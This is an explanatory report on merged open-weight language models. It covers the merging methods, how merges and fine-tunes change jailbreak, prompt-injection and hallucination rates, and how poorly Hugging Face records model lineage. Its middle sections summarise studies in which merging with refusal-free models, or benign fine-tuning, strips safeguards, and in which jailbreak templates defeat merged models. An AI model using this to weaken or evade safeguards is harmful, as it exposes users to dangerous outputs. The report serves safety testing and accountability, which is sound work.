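# Merged open-weight AI models: tracing their origins and assigning responsibility for them

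## What a merged model is and who takes part in making one

A merged model is an AI model that someone makes by doing arithmetic on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of two or more existing models, usually without further training. The technique depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Merging needs no training data and often no hardware beyond a laptop. Hobbyists, academic groups and companies all merge models. Many publish the results on the site where they found the parent models, chiefly the hosting platform Hugging Face, and others can then merge them again.

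Model merging is older than language models. Wolfe's *Model Merging: A Survey* traces it to the mid-1990s and to work on ensembles, which average the answers of several neural networks. An ensemble of five networks costs about five times as much to run as one. Researchers found that they could instead average the parameters of simple networks and get similar accuracy from a single network. The models available to merge have improved a great deal since then. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, according to an estimate in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) based on a composite benchmark score.

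### Weights, base models, fine-tunes and adapters

A language model is a fixed series of calculations that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The calculations use billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights by repeatedly feeding in text, measuring the error of the prediction, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result is one or more files of numbers. The files don't label which numbers carry knowledge of anatomy and which make the model decline a dangerous request.

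A developer first trains a base model on a very broad collection of text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). This is the most expensive stage of training. Fine-tuning continues the training for a much shorter time on narrower data, such as medical papers or chat transcripts, and changes the weights surprisingly little. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002. Continued pre-training, where a developer trains a model on a large new body of text, can change weights by around 0.03.

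A full fine-tune produces a new file as large as the base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to store much less, by freezing the base weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter, that holds only the change. The adapter is small because it stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table in GPT-3 can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers, while two thin tables of 12,288 by 4 hold fewer than 100,000 in total. Applied to only some of GPT-3's tables, the method cut the file for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user loads the base together with the adapter and can swap one adapter for another. The user can also add the change into the base weights and subtract it later to get the base back.

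### Two parents and a merge: A, B and M

The following example is invented but typical. An organisation trains a base model with 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and releases it. A medical team fine-tunes the base and publishes the result, model A, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Someone else fine-tunes the same base for role-play, which weakens its safeguards against harmful answers, and publishes model B under a licence that forbids commercial use. A hobbyist downloads A and B, averages their weights and uploads the result as model M. A company finds M and builds it into a product.

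Here are three of the 7 billion weights. The changes are far larger than real ones, to keep the sums readable.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A (medical) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B (role-play) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A minus base | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| B minus base | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| M (average of A and B) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Weight 1 changed only in A and weight 2 only in B, and M has half of each change. Weight 3 changed in the same way in both parents, so M has all of that change.

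### The arithmetic of merging

The hobbyist's method is a weighted average, which a program applies to every weight separately:

M = α × A + (1 − α) × B

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1, and the hobbyist chose 0.5. With more than two parents, each has its own coefficient, and the coefficients sum to 1.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with the changes instead. They define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, which for A gives (0.4, 0, 0.2) and for B (0, −0.2, 0.2). To merge, they add the task vectors to the base, scaled by a factor λ:

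M = base + λ × [(A − base) + (B − base)]

With λ at 0.5 this gives (1.2, 0.9, 1.2), exactly the hobbyist's M, so averaging two fine-tunes of one base is a special case of task arithmetic. With λ at 1 it gives (1.4, 0.8, 1.4). Both parents' changes are now applied in full, and weight 3 ends up further from the base than in either parent because both had moved it in the same direction. Ilharco and colleagues picked λ by testing on held-out data. In their experiments with image classifiers, adding two task vectors produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With eight task vectors, the figure fell to 91.2%. Subtraction also works. When they subtracted task vectors from their largest image model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks dropped from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on an unrelated control task fell by less than three points.

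Later methods mostly adjust how the changes combine. Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of the straight line used in plain averaging. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that SLERP is used because a straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is too short. A and B point in nearly the same direction, so SLERP makes little difference here and gives about (1.203, 0.903, 1.203).

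*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents TIES, a method that first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then picks the direction (up or down) with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction, leaving out zeros. If no changes are discarded and λ is 1, TIES merges A and B into (1.4, 0.8, 1.2). This keeps B's full change to weight 2, which the hobbyist's average halves.

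DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, deletes a random share *p* of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the expected total the same. The user then merges the remaining changes by another method. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. Because the deletion is random, two people who follow the same recipe with different random draws get different weights.

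None of this requires programming. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that works from a short configuration file in which the user names the parents, the method and the coefficients. The tool loads only the pieces it needs at any moment, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. The paper's example resembles the invented one: a merge of Meditron-7B, a medical fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, with the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. The plain average beat both parents on all six benchmarks. On US medical licensing questions it scored 39.1, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 48.4, against 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model. Goddard and colleagues write that all their merges outperformed Meditron on medical benchmarks, but by their own figures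 the merge that combined DARE with TIES scored 36.4 on the licensing questions, two points below Meditron.

Hobbyists merging models from a public site should probably expect smaller gains than in that case. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open-weight base models and twelve public fine-tunes of each, merged random selections of two to twelve at a time, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally under 1%. TIES hardly moved from the base, which may be partly because it was given a scaling factor of 0.1, while task arithmetic was given 1. The typical gain still looks small, but people can try many merges because each one takes little compute.

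### Why the parents are nearly always relatives

Averaging matches weights by their position in the file, so the parent models need the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers, widths, and arrangement of parts. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 40, eight layers have nothing to be averaged with.

Averaging two models' weights takes more than a matching layout, because units in the same position may serve different functions in separately trained networks. Each layer contains many processing units, and reordering them along with their connections does not change what the network computes, so a layer of *n* units has *n*! equivalent orderings. For example, unit 1 in one network might respond to drug names and unit 2 to dates, while in another network the roles are reversed. Averaging the two networks would produce two units that each respond weakly to both. Models fine-tuned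 from the same base avoid this problem because they start with the same ordering and fine-tuning barely changes it.

Shared ancestry also keeps the parents close together. Song and Zheng give a bound on how much averaging can hurt, where loss is the measure of a model's error:

loss(average) − mean loss of A and B ≤ (*L*/8) × ‖A − B‖²

The term ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and *L* limits how sharply the loss can curve. Two fine-tunes that each moved only slightly from one base are close together, typically in the same broad valley of low error, which also contains their midpoint. Two models trained from scratch usually sit in different valleys with a ridge of high error between them. Song and Zheng acknowledge that nobody has fully explained why, in models with billions of weights, the valley stays wide enough to hold fine-tunes for such different purposes.

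There are exceptions to the need for a common ancestor. *Transport and Merge* (February 2026) describes a method that feeds a small set of sample inputs to two models of different design, matches the units that respond alike, and fuses the weights according to that matching. It reports consistent gains in low-resource languages and specialist domains. But the thesis *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms* (2026) describes the merging of unlike models as largely unsolved at large scale, and nearly all the methods it surveys assume one architecture and one starting point. MergeKit can also stack whole layers from several models into a deeper one without averaging. In an ordinary merge like M, the parents need a common ancestor, so identifying one parent narrows the search for the others.

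### Who controls what

Four kinds of participant stand between the base model and the company's product. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, separates the parties by the decisions each can make. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and publicly supports open weights.

The original developer trained the base model, chose the data, tests and documentation, and decided whether to release the weights. Its control mostly ends after release. It cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the model or ensure that its safeguards stay in place, and it may never learn that M exists.

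A modifier changes a model and passes it on. In the example, the medical team, the maker of B and the hobbyist are all modifiers. The two fine-tuners chose their training data. The hobbyist chose the parents and the coefficients but may have seen none of the data the parents were trained on. All three decide what to test before uploading a model and what to write about its origins.

The host stores and distributes the files. It controls what its pages display about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploads, and what restrictions it puts on access.

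The deployer is the company that puts M into a product. It decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system logs. It can also test M and decide not to use it, but it cannot reconstruct the hobbyist's choices with any certainty if the hobbyist left no record of them. One party can fill several roles, as when a company merges models in-house and ships the result.

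### A blended model and a separable library

Like people who merge models, software developers often build on other people's work. A program that relies on an encryption library usually keeps it as a separate file with a name and a version number. When somebody finds a flaw, the library's maintainers publish a corrected version and the developer swaps the file. Some programs compile the library into themselves, but its source code remains separate, so the developer can rebuild the program with the corrected version. At Drupal, according to Buytaert, the security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

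M does not contain B as a separate file, so if B's maker corrects a fault and publishes a new version, M does not change. Weight 2 of M is 0.9, the midpoint of 1.0 and 0.8, but 1.1 and 0.7 would give the same result, so the original weights cannot be recovered from that number alone. Someone who has the base, the old B and the exact recipe can subtract B's share. This leaves (1.2, 1.0, 1.1), which is the base plus half of A's changes, a model nobody has tested. The company cannot do this subtraction because it has only M.

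A repair therefore has to start from the parent models. The hobbyist has to merge A with the corrected B and upload a new M. The company then has to notice the new version, download about 14 gigabytes (at two bytes per weight) and repeat its tests, because any part of the new file may differ from the old one. An adapter avoids most of this work while it stays a separate file. Once someone merges it into the base model and publishes only the result, anyone who downloads it faces the same problem as the company using M.

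## How merging and fine-tuning change a model's safety

The company that downloaded M may find published safety tests of A and B, but those tests mostly don't describe M. Depending on the parents and the recipe, a merged model can be safer than both parents, less safe than both, or somewhere in between. A chat model's safeguards come largely from the small weight changes made during fine-tuning, which merging halves, trims or overwrites.

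In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging a badly aligned model with safety-trained ones can compromise the merged model's safety. They proposed tuning each merge on synthetic safety data. They tested the merged model by giving it a fixed list of prompts and having a classifier label the answers. Most researchers since then have used the same kind of test, which misses a good deal.

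### Eight merges from Hugging Face

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, includes three tests of eight merged language models that people actually download, and of their parents. The hallucination test uses 10,000 news passages and labels each result as faithful or as containing invented material. The jailbreak test counts how many of 520 harmful test cases get past the model's safeguards. The prompt injection test has 4,900 cases in which instructions planted in a text are meant to divert the model from its task. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

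The merges tended to match either their best or their worst parent, and rarely came near the parents' average. On hallucination, for example, the first and third merges came close to their better parent, while the second nearly matched its worse one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the parent closest to a tipping point on a given risk outweighs the others, but they did not test this.

Eight merges is a small sample, and the selection favoured popular models. Five of the eight come from one family, Qwen2.5. The paper names only seven of the eight merges, although its total of 105 parent-child pairs implies that the unnamed one had two parents. The analysis also ignores the merging coefficients, and a merge that is nine parts model A to one part model B would resemble A for that reason alone.

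The hallucination scores need checking before anyone relies on them. The printed formula divides the number of *faithful* passages by the total, but the text treats a higher score as more hallucination. The results stand if this is only an error in the write-up, but if the scores were computed with the printed formula, "best parent" and "worst parent" are swapped in every hallucination result. The broader finding would still hold, because reversing the scale doesn't change how far a merge is from the average.

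### Controlled merges

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged the same parents by several methods, with more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, that drew a harmful answer. Breadcrumbs discards both the largest and the smallest changes, and Model Stock pulls the average of the parents back towards the base. The last row is the paper's own method, which was designed to protect safety.

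| | Llama 3 chat + maths | Llama 3 chat + code | Mistral chat + maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.5 | 21.5 | 54.8 |
| Specialist parent | 42.0 | 61.3 | 46.0 |
| Average of the parents | 31.8 | 41.4 | 50.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 38.0 | 55.8 |
| TIES | 35.8 | 45.0 | 62.0 |
| Breadcrumbs | 33.0 | 39.5 | 63.8 |
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 17.3 | no usable answers |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 14.8 | 16.0 |

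Excluding the last row, six of the eleven scored merges came within five points of their parents' average, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern in Chen and colleagues' eight merges. Four others fell outside their parents' range. All three Mistral merges were less safe than either parent (task arithmetic by only one point), and the Model Stock merge of the chat and code models was safer than both. Results for the chat and code pair ranged from 17.3% to 45.0%, depending on the merging method.

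In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between four merging methods, whose results were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. They made 120 merges by adding the changes from one fine-tune to a safety-trained chat model, using three chat models, two fine-tunes, the four methods and five coefficients. The results were probably similar because each merge contained only one set of changes, so there were no conflicts to resolve.

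In these experiments, the effect of a fine-tune depended on the model receiving it. The Qwen and Llama chat models gave harmful answers to 20% and 17% of requests. Both figures fell when a harmless maths fine-tune was added, though Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored copyright requests. Mistral started at 48%, and the maths fine-tune raised that figure at every coefficient.

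The other fine-tune was a public model with its refusals removed. Adding it to Qwen steadily raised the share of harmful answers as the coefficient grew, to 46% at 0.6 and 61% at 1. At 0.6, the Qwen and Llama merges both scored between their parents. The Qwen result was very close to the roughly 45% that a straight line between coefficients 0 and 1 would give. The Llama merge scored 31%, compared with 39% by the same calculation.

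A merged model can keep one parent's safety behaviour and lose most of the other's. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two safety-trained versions of a small Gemma model. One parent graded the harmfulness of medical prompts with 77.0% accuracy, and the other refused 88.0% of jailbreak attempts. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but they graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four grades. The refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading training, and at least one of the methods, TIES, favours larger changes.

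The difference in the amount of training data didn't fully explain the result. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on as little data as the grading model, grading still collapsed under three of the four merging methods. Under the fourth, a combination of DARE and TIES, grading recovered only to 20.0%, and refusals dropped to 29.2%. Each parent had passed a safety test, but the merged model failed one of the two tests. The experiment used one pair of parents and one model of a billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

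A merged model can also show harmful behaviour that tests of its parent models did not reveal, and Song and Zheng call for an evaluation that includes adversarial testing of the merged model.

### Passing a fixed test and failing under attack

In a fixed test, the model receives each harmful request once, but real attackers rephrase and try again. Ma, Shi and colleagues therefore ran automated attacks on some of their merges, using 50 of the requests. Under the first attack, the rate of harmful answers rose from 10–24% to 28–38% for the Qwen maths merges and stayed at 12% or below for the Llama maths merges. Under the second, which used publicly known jailbreak templates, the rates were 66–76% for Qwen and 22–24% for Llama.

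With only fifty requests, a score of 28% has a 95% interval of 17% to 42%. But Qwen and Llama ranked in the same order under three different kinds of attack, so the ordering is hard to dismiss as noise.

Gemma-2-9B merged with a maths fine-tune was the extreme case. It gave harmful answers to only 2% of the fixed requests, the lowest rate of the six models tested, but to 60% under the template attack. It inherited this weakness, which the fixed test did not detect, from the unmerged Gemma, whose rate under the same attack was 64%.

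### Full fine-tuning and adapters

A and B are themselves fine-tunes, so the same question applies one step earlier in their lineage. Chen and colleagues compared 75 popular fine-tunes with the models they came from. The table shows the median change in each score, with the box-plot range, excluding outliers, in brackets.

| Change in risk score | Full fine-tuning (19 pairs) | Adapters (16 pairs) |
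|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) |
| Jailbreak | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) |
| Prompt injection | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |

Full fine-tuning consistently made models easier to hijack with planted instructions (prompt injection). It made some models easier to jailbreak and others harder. It appears to have reduced hallucination slightly, but if the printed formula is right, hallucination increased. The adapters changed little, apart from some outliers on prompt injection. The other 40 pairs, which used rarer or undocumented kinds of fine-tuning, fell between full fine-tuning and adapters on prompt injection, with a median rise of 0.11. Chen and colleagues recommend adapters where safety and stability come first.

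That advice goes further than the evidence. The models in the two groups differ, as do their training data and purposes, and adapters may be popular for smaller jobs. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment, training adapters on school maths or biomedical questions for four chat models. Harmful answers increased in all eight combinations. After training on the maths data, which contained nothing harmful, Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 28.3%, and Llama 2's from 5.0% to 27.8%.

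*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. Training an adapter is as much a reason to retest a model as retraining all its weights.

### What a merge gains in capability

Merging doesn't reliably make models better, which makes its safety risk harder to accept. Hitit and colleagues, whose random merges of public fine-tunes typically gained less than 1%, tested two Llama and two Qwen base models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model across the sixteen benchmarks. With task arithmetic, merges of two fine-tunes beat the base 49% of the time, merges of four 88%, and merges of six or more every time.

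A hobbyist who merges two fine-tunes picked at random has a roughly even chance of improving on the base model. Merging all twelve fine-tunes produced an average gain of only about one point. The larger merges also beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models, but never for Llama 3.1 8B.

The newer methods did no better overall. Model Stock, like TIES, stayed close to the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which first break the weight changes into their main directions, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points when merging all twelve models. Subspace Boosting, a third method of this kind, roughly matched plain task arithmetic on large merges but lost 4.5 points on pairs. Merges did better when the parents had clearly separate tasks. A model that combined maths and medical specialists performed nearly as well on each subject as a merge of specialists in that subject alone.

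None of the sixteen benchmarks measures refusal. The pool of fine-tunes for each Llama model included one with its refusals removed, so every twelve-model Llama merge included such a fine-tune. Those made with task arithmetic still beat their base models on average accuracy, so a modifier who looked only at those scores would have no reason to hesitate before publishing them.

### Merging methods that preserve safety training

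Merging can also repair some of the damage. The simplest approach, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averages a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it started from. Djuhera and colleagues tested a version of this on Llama 3.1 after maths training, and it cut harmful answers from 28.3% to 13.5% while lowering maths accuracy by about one point. The results were worse on Qwen2.5, where harmful answers fell from 22.1% to 17.7% and maths accuracy fell from 77.0% to 65.7%.

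Their own method, SafeMERGE, changes only the layers that seem to need it. It first subtracts an unaligned model from its safety-trained version, layer by layer, to estimate what safety training did to the weights. It then compares the fine-tune's change in each layer, Δ, with the part of that change that lies along the safety directions, *C*Δ:

ρ = cos(Δ, *C*Δ)

A low ρ means that the fine-tune moved the layer in a direction unrelated to safety training. If ρ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method blends that layer with the matching layer *S* of an adapter trained on safety examples:

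new Δ = α × Δ + (1 − α) × *S*

Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers fell to 8.8%, below the 11.3% it had before the maths training, and its maths accuracy stayed at 78.5%. The repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat model in six of the eight combinations, and both exceptions were Llama 2 models.

LED-Merging works on individual weights. It uses sample questions to estimate which weights matter for each task, keeps the changes to those weights, and drops changes where two parents conflict on the same weight. All three merges in the table above were safer than both parents. However, a merged model can lose much of its parents' ability. The merge of the Llama 3 chat and maths models solved 49.9% of a set of school maths problems, while its parents solved 81.1% and 79.0%. Ordinary methods did little better on that pair, with TIES at 55.4%. Ma, Liu and colleagues report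 in their abstract that the method preserves 95% of utility, but in their own results the merge of all three Llama models kept only 66% of the maths model's score.

The SafeMERGE and LED-Merging results come from fixed prompts. Ma, Shi and colleagues also tested their method, SubSafe-Merge, under attack. The method compares a chat model with a copy that has lost its refusals, estimates which directions in the weights produce refusals, and removes any change along those directions from the fine-tune being merged in. On the Qwen merge with the refusal-free model, harmful answers fell from 46% to 18% on fixed prompts and from 54% to 36% under attack, with no loss in maths. On Mistral, the rate of harmful answers on fixed prompts returned to that of the original chat model, but the rate under attack fell only from 68% to 66%.

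The method also failed on a model whose makers had removed its refusals by a different kind of training. Harmful answers fell only from 47% to 45%. A modifier who doesn't know how a parent model lost its safeguards can't rely on this method to restore them.

Blending a chat model with its raw base pulls it away from safety training, whereas all the methods above pull a model towards it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level as the base's share grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that such a blend is always at least as safe as the base, and that it therefore adds no new risk, because the base is already public. Its tests of two models at different blend ratios are consistent with that claim but can't establish it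 for every blend, and the three Mistral merges show that merging two fine-tunes can produce a model less safe than either.

### What to test again and what can carry over

The hobbyist can't use the behavioural scores of A or B in place of testing M. M needs its own tests for refusal, hallucination and prompt injection, whatever the law may require. The refusal tests should include both attacks that adapt to the model and harmless requests. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, one parent answered every harmless prompt and the other answered 73.8% of them, while the merges answered between 72.9% and 81.0%.

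General ability needs testing alongside safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues point out that a model damaged by merging may refuse everything and so look safe. If the company wants M to sort patients' questions by urgency, it has to test that ability directly, because the Gemma merge lost the ability to make fine judgements of this kind.

Safety test results apply only to the file tested. On the 50-request subset, increasing the coefficient of the refusal-free fine-tune from 0.2 to 1 raised Qwen's share of harmful answers from 30% to 66%, so each new merge recipe needs its own tests. Compressing a model to fewer bits per weight can also change its behavior. In four groups of models that Chen and colleagues examined, 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly behaved like the originals, but 2-bit copies of the two smallest models behaved markedly differently.

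The hobbyist can still reuse the parents' test sets and procedures, and can use the parents' scores to decide which models to merge. A known weakness in a parent shows where to look first in the child, as with Gemma, but the child may not have it to the same degree. The Llama 3 code model gave harmful answers to 61% of requests, while one merge containing it did so for only 17%. Hazardous knowledge may be more stable than refusal, so a parent's hazardous-knowledge score is a reasonable provisional estimate for the child. But the evidence for this comes from blends of a tuned model with its own base, which is a narrower case than M.

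Testing a merged model costs far more than making it. Chen and colleagues interviewed industry developers, who thought most people building on these models could not afford thorough benchmark testing.

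## What model hubs record about a model's parents

The published tests of A and B can guide the testing of M only if the company knows that M came from A and B. To find that out, it usually has to rely on the page where the hobbyist uploaded M. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parents on its page, and those who do are nearly always right. But in an audit of popular models, about a third of the derivatives had no parent listed.

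### The base-model field

Each model's page displays its model card, a text file in which the uploader describes the model. At the top of the file is a block of metadata, meaning labelled fields that software can read, such as the licence and the language. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that one of these fields, `base_model`, can hold a single parent or a list. For M, the hobbyist would write something like this:

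```
base_model:
- medical-team/model-A
- roleplay-fan/model-B
base_model_relation: merge
```

A model on Hugging Face can have one of four relations to its parents: fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version (a copy compressed to fewer bits per weight). Hugging Face infers the relation unless the uploader sets it. The model's page then shows its parents, and users can search for every model listed with a given model as its base. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes the same relations on another hub.

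The field has no place for the merging method or coefficients, so the entry for M would be identical whether M was 90% A or 10% A. It also lists each parent by name, without a version or checksum. If B's maker replaces B's files in May, the entry for a merge made in March still points to "model-B", which now refers to different files. Chen and colleagues found that 145,445 models, 8% of the hub, changed substantively after release within 17 weeks of 2025. A separate field lets uploaders point to a newer version, but only 1,899 repositories used it.

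Uploaders provide all of this information voluntarily. Hugging Face says in its online course that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Its documentation doesn't mention comparing the uploaded weights with those of the declared parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) calls the field "optional and unverified". The hobbyist could leave B out or name a more respectable model instead.

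Hugging Face tries to fill the gaps. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, it once ran a volunteer drive to propose missing entries. Its staff also propose them. In *Add base model metadata*, for example, staff member davanstrien offered to add a fine-tune's parent so that users would better understand the model's lineage.

### Few merges, many chains

Chen and colleagues read the metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. They found 540,838 derivatives with a declared parent, of which 12,799, or 2.4%, were merges. (The paper also gives 540,838 as the number of parent-child relations. That can't be right, because a merge has at least two parents, and the paper's other totals fit a count of models.)

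Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025), in *HuggingGraph*, made a separate count five days later.

| Declared derivatives | Chen and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes and adapters | 427,475 | 194,465 |
| Quantized versions | 100,564 | 98,143 |
| Merges | 12,799 | 13,028 |
| Merges as a share of the total | 2.4% | 4.3% |

The two studies report similar numbers of merges but different numbers of fine-tunes. The fine-tune counts may differ partly because Rahman and colleagues set out to map language models, while a third of the fine-tunes with a known task in the other study handled images. In both studies, merges are a small share of declared derivatives.

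Chen and colleagues then traced every route from a model with no declared parent to a model with no declared children. They call each route a chain and classify it by its most frequent operation. Merging was the most frequent operation in 48.5% of the 1,008,871 chains, and fine-tuning in 45.4%.

Merges can account for nearly half of the chains while making up only 2.4% of the models, because each merge adds one model but several chains. Two chains end at M, one through A and one through B. If someone merges M with another two-parent merge, four chains end at the resulting model.

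In an invented family with roughly the real proportions, a base model has 640 fine-tunes, and 638 of them have no children. Someone merges the other two fine-tunes twice, with different coefficients, then merges the two results twice, and continues this way for eight rounds in total. That makes 16 merges, or 2.4% of the 656 derivatives. The number of routes to each new model doubles every round, so each of the last two models has 256 routes back to the base. Merges therefore make up most of the steps in 512 of the family's 1,150 chains, or 45%.

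The real totals show the same effect. By subtraction, 516,374 of the declared derivatives had no declared children, so there would be that many chains if every derivative had exactly one parent. The other 492,000 or so chains, 49% of the total, exist only because some models declare several parents.

So the 48.5% describes routes and is weak evidence of how a typical model was made. A heavily merged model can account for hundreds of chains, so the average chain length of six doesn't support Chen and colleagues' inference that most models come from a long series of steps. When they grouped models by common ancestor instead, 82% of the families involved only one kind of operation, and those families averaged three models. The chain count is better evidence of how many paths a fault could take through the few families where people merge models that are already merged.

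The extreme cases also show how loosely people use the field. One merge from the Llama 3.2 family, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, listed 65 parents. A quantized copy of it listed 65 as well, although its only parent was presumably the merge itself. The copy's publisher probably carried the list over. The longest chain has 40 steps, from Cohere's Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer, and every step counts as fine-tuning. Judging by the name, someone was removing layers, and the field has no label for that.

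### Declared parents are usually right, but many are missing

To check the declarations, Chen and colleagues sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two reviewers compared each model's card with official documentation, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 177 models that declared a parent, 172 (97.2%) did so correctly. The other 201 declared nothing, but 79 of them were derivatives. So 31.5% of the true derivatives declared no parent, with a sampling error of about six points either way.

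The real share of missing parents could well be higher. The reviewers worked from documents and their own expertise, so they could easily have missed a parent that an uploader had concealed. The sample also covers only popular models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models across the whole hub have no documented parentage, though that figure includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. The 97.2% covers all kinds of derivative, so it is weak evidence about whether uploaders list every parent of a merge.

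Some of the missing information is elsewhere on the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested 2,055 parent-child pairs, nearly all fine-tunes, using cards stripped of their metadata. In 54.3% of cases, the correct parent was among the model names in the remaining text. Researchers who map lineage therefore tend to combine sources. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), for example, uses several kinds of metadata because any single field may be incomplete.

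A hub may record a model's parent without recording how the model was made from it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method were empty. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags. Many merges that had looked like single steps then appeared to be part of longer sequences, with fine-tuning or compression before or after the merge. These sequences are predicted, not confirmed, but they suggest that declared records make merged models' histories look simpler than they are.

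### When a parent disappears

A correct entry can also stop being useful when the parent model it names is deleted. Over the 17 weeks to 2 July 2025, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 6,190 deleted models a week. Only about 127 of them were parents of other models, but their removal broke 1,440 chains and left 528 downstream models a week untraceable. At that rate, about 27,000 models a year would lose part of their lineage, equal to 5% of the declared derivatives in the snapshot.

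If B's maker deletes B and nobody has kept a copy, the company can no longer test B for a suspected weakness, and nobody can repeat the merge with a repaired B. Chen and colleagues advise developers to keep local copies of important parents where the licence allows it. They also suggest that Hugging Face offer fixed snapshots of a model's whole lineage, much as some package managers let developers lock the exact versions of the software they depend on.

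### Why uploaders leave parents out

Some of the gaps look like oversights. Chen and colleagues point out that Google's own gemma-2b-it had no link to its base model. Other gaps arise because the relation field offers only a few labels. A conversion of Qwen3-0.6B to another file format appeared as a fine-tune, because the field has no label for conversion, pruning (removing parts of a model) or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

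In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). Only 22% of the publishers said that more than 80% of their models were completely documented. Nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always hindered documentation, and almost two-fifths said that technical complexity did. Only about one in ten said they often or always withheld information because details of the base model were proprietary.

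Secrecy therefore looks like a minor cause, at least among the people who answered. But only 7% of publishers and 5% of users responded, and someone who had hidden a model's parent would be unlikely to reply or to admit it.

Users don't press hard for the information either. A quarter rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, and only 6% put undocumented upstream models among their top three worries. Fewer than a third of each group, publishers and users, had managed to trace a lineage past the immediate parent. They blamed information scattered across sites (54% of publishers, 42% of users), undocumented base models (40% and 45%), and overlapping changes that are hard to disentangle, which merging normally produces (36% and 24%).

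To verify a base model, 60% of publishers and 40% of users check the platform's metadata, while 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspect the weights or audit the model by hand. The most common check therefore relies on unverified information from the same page that declares the base model.

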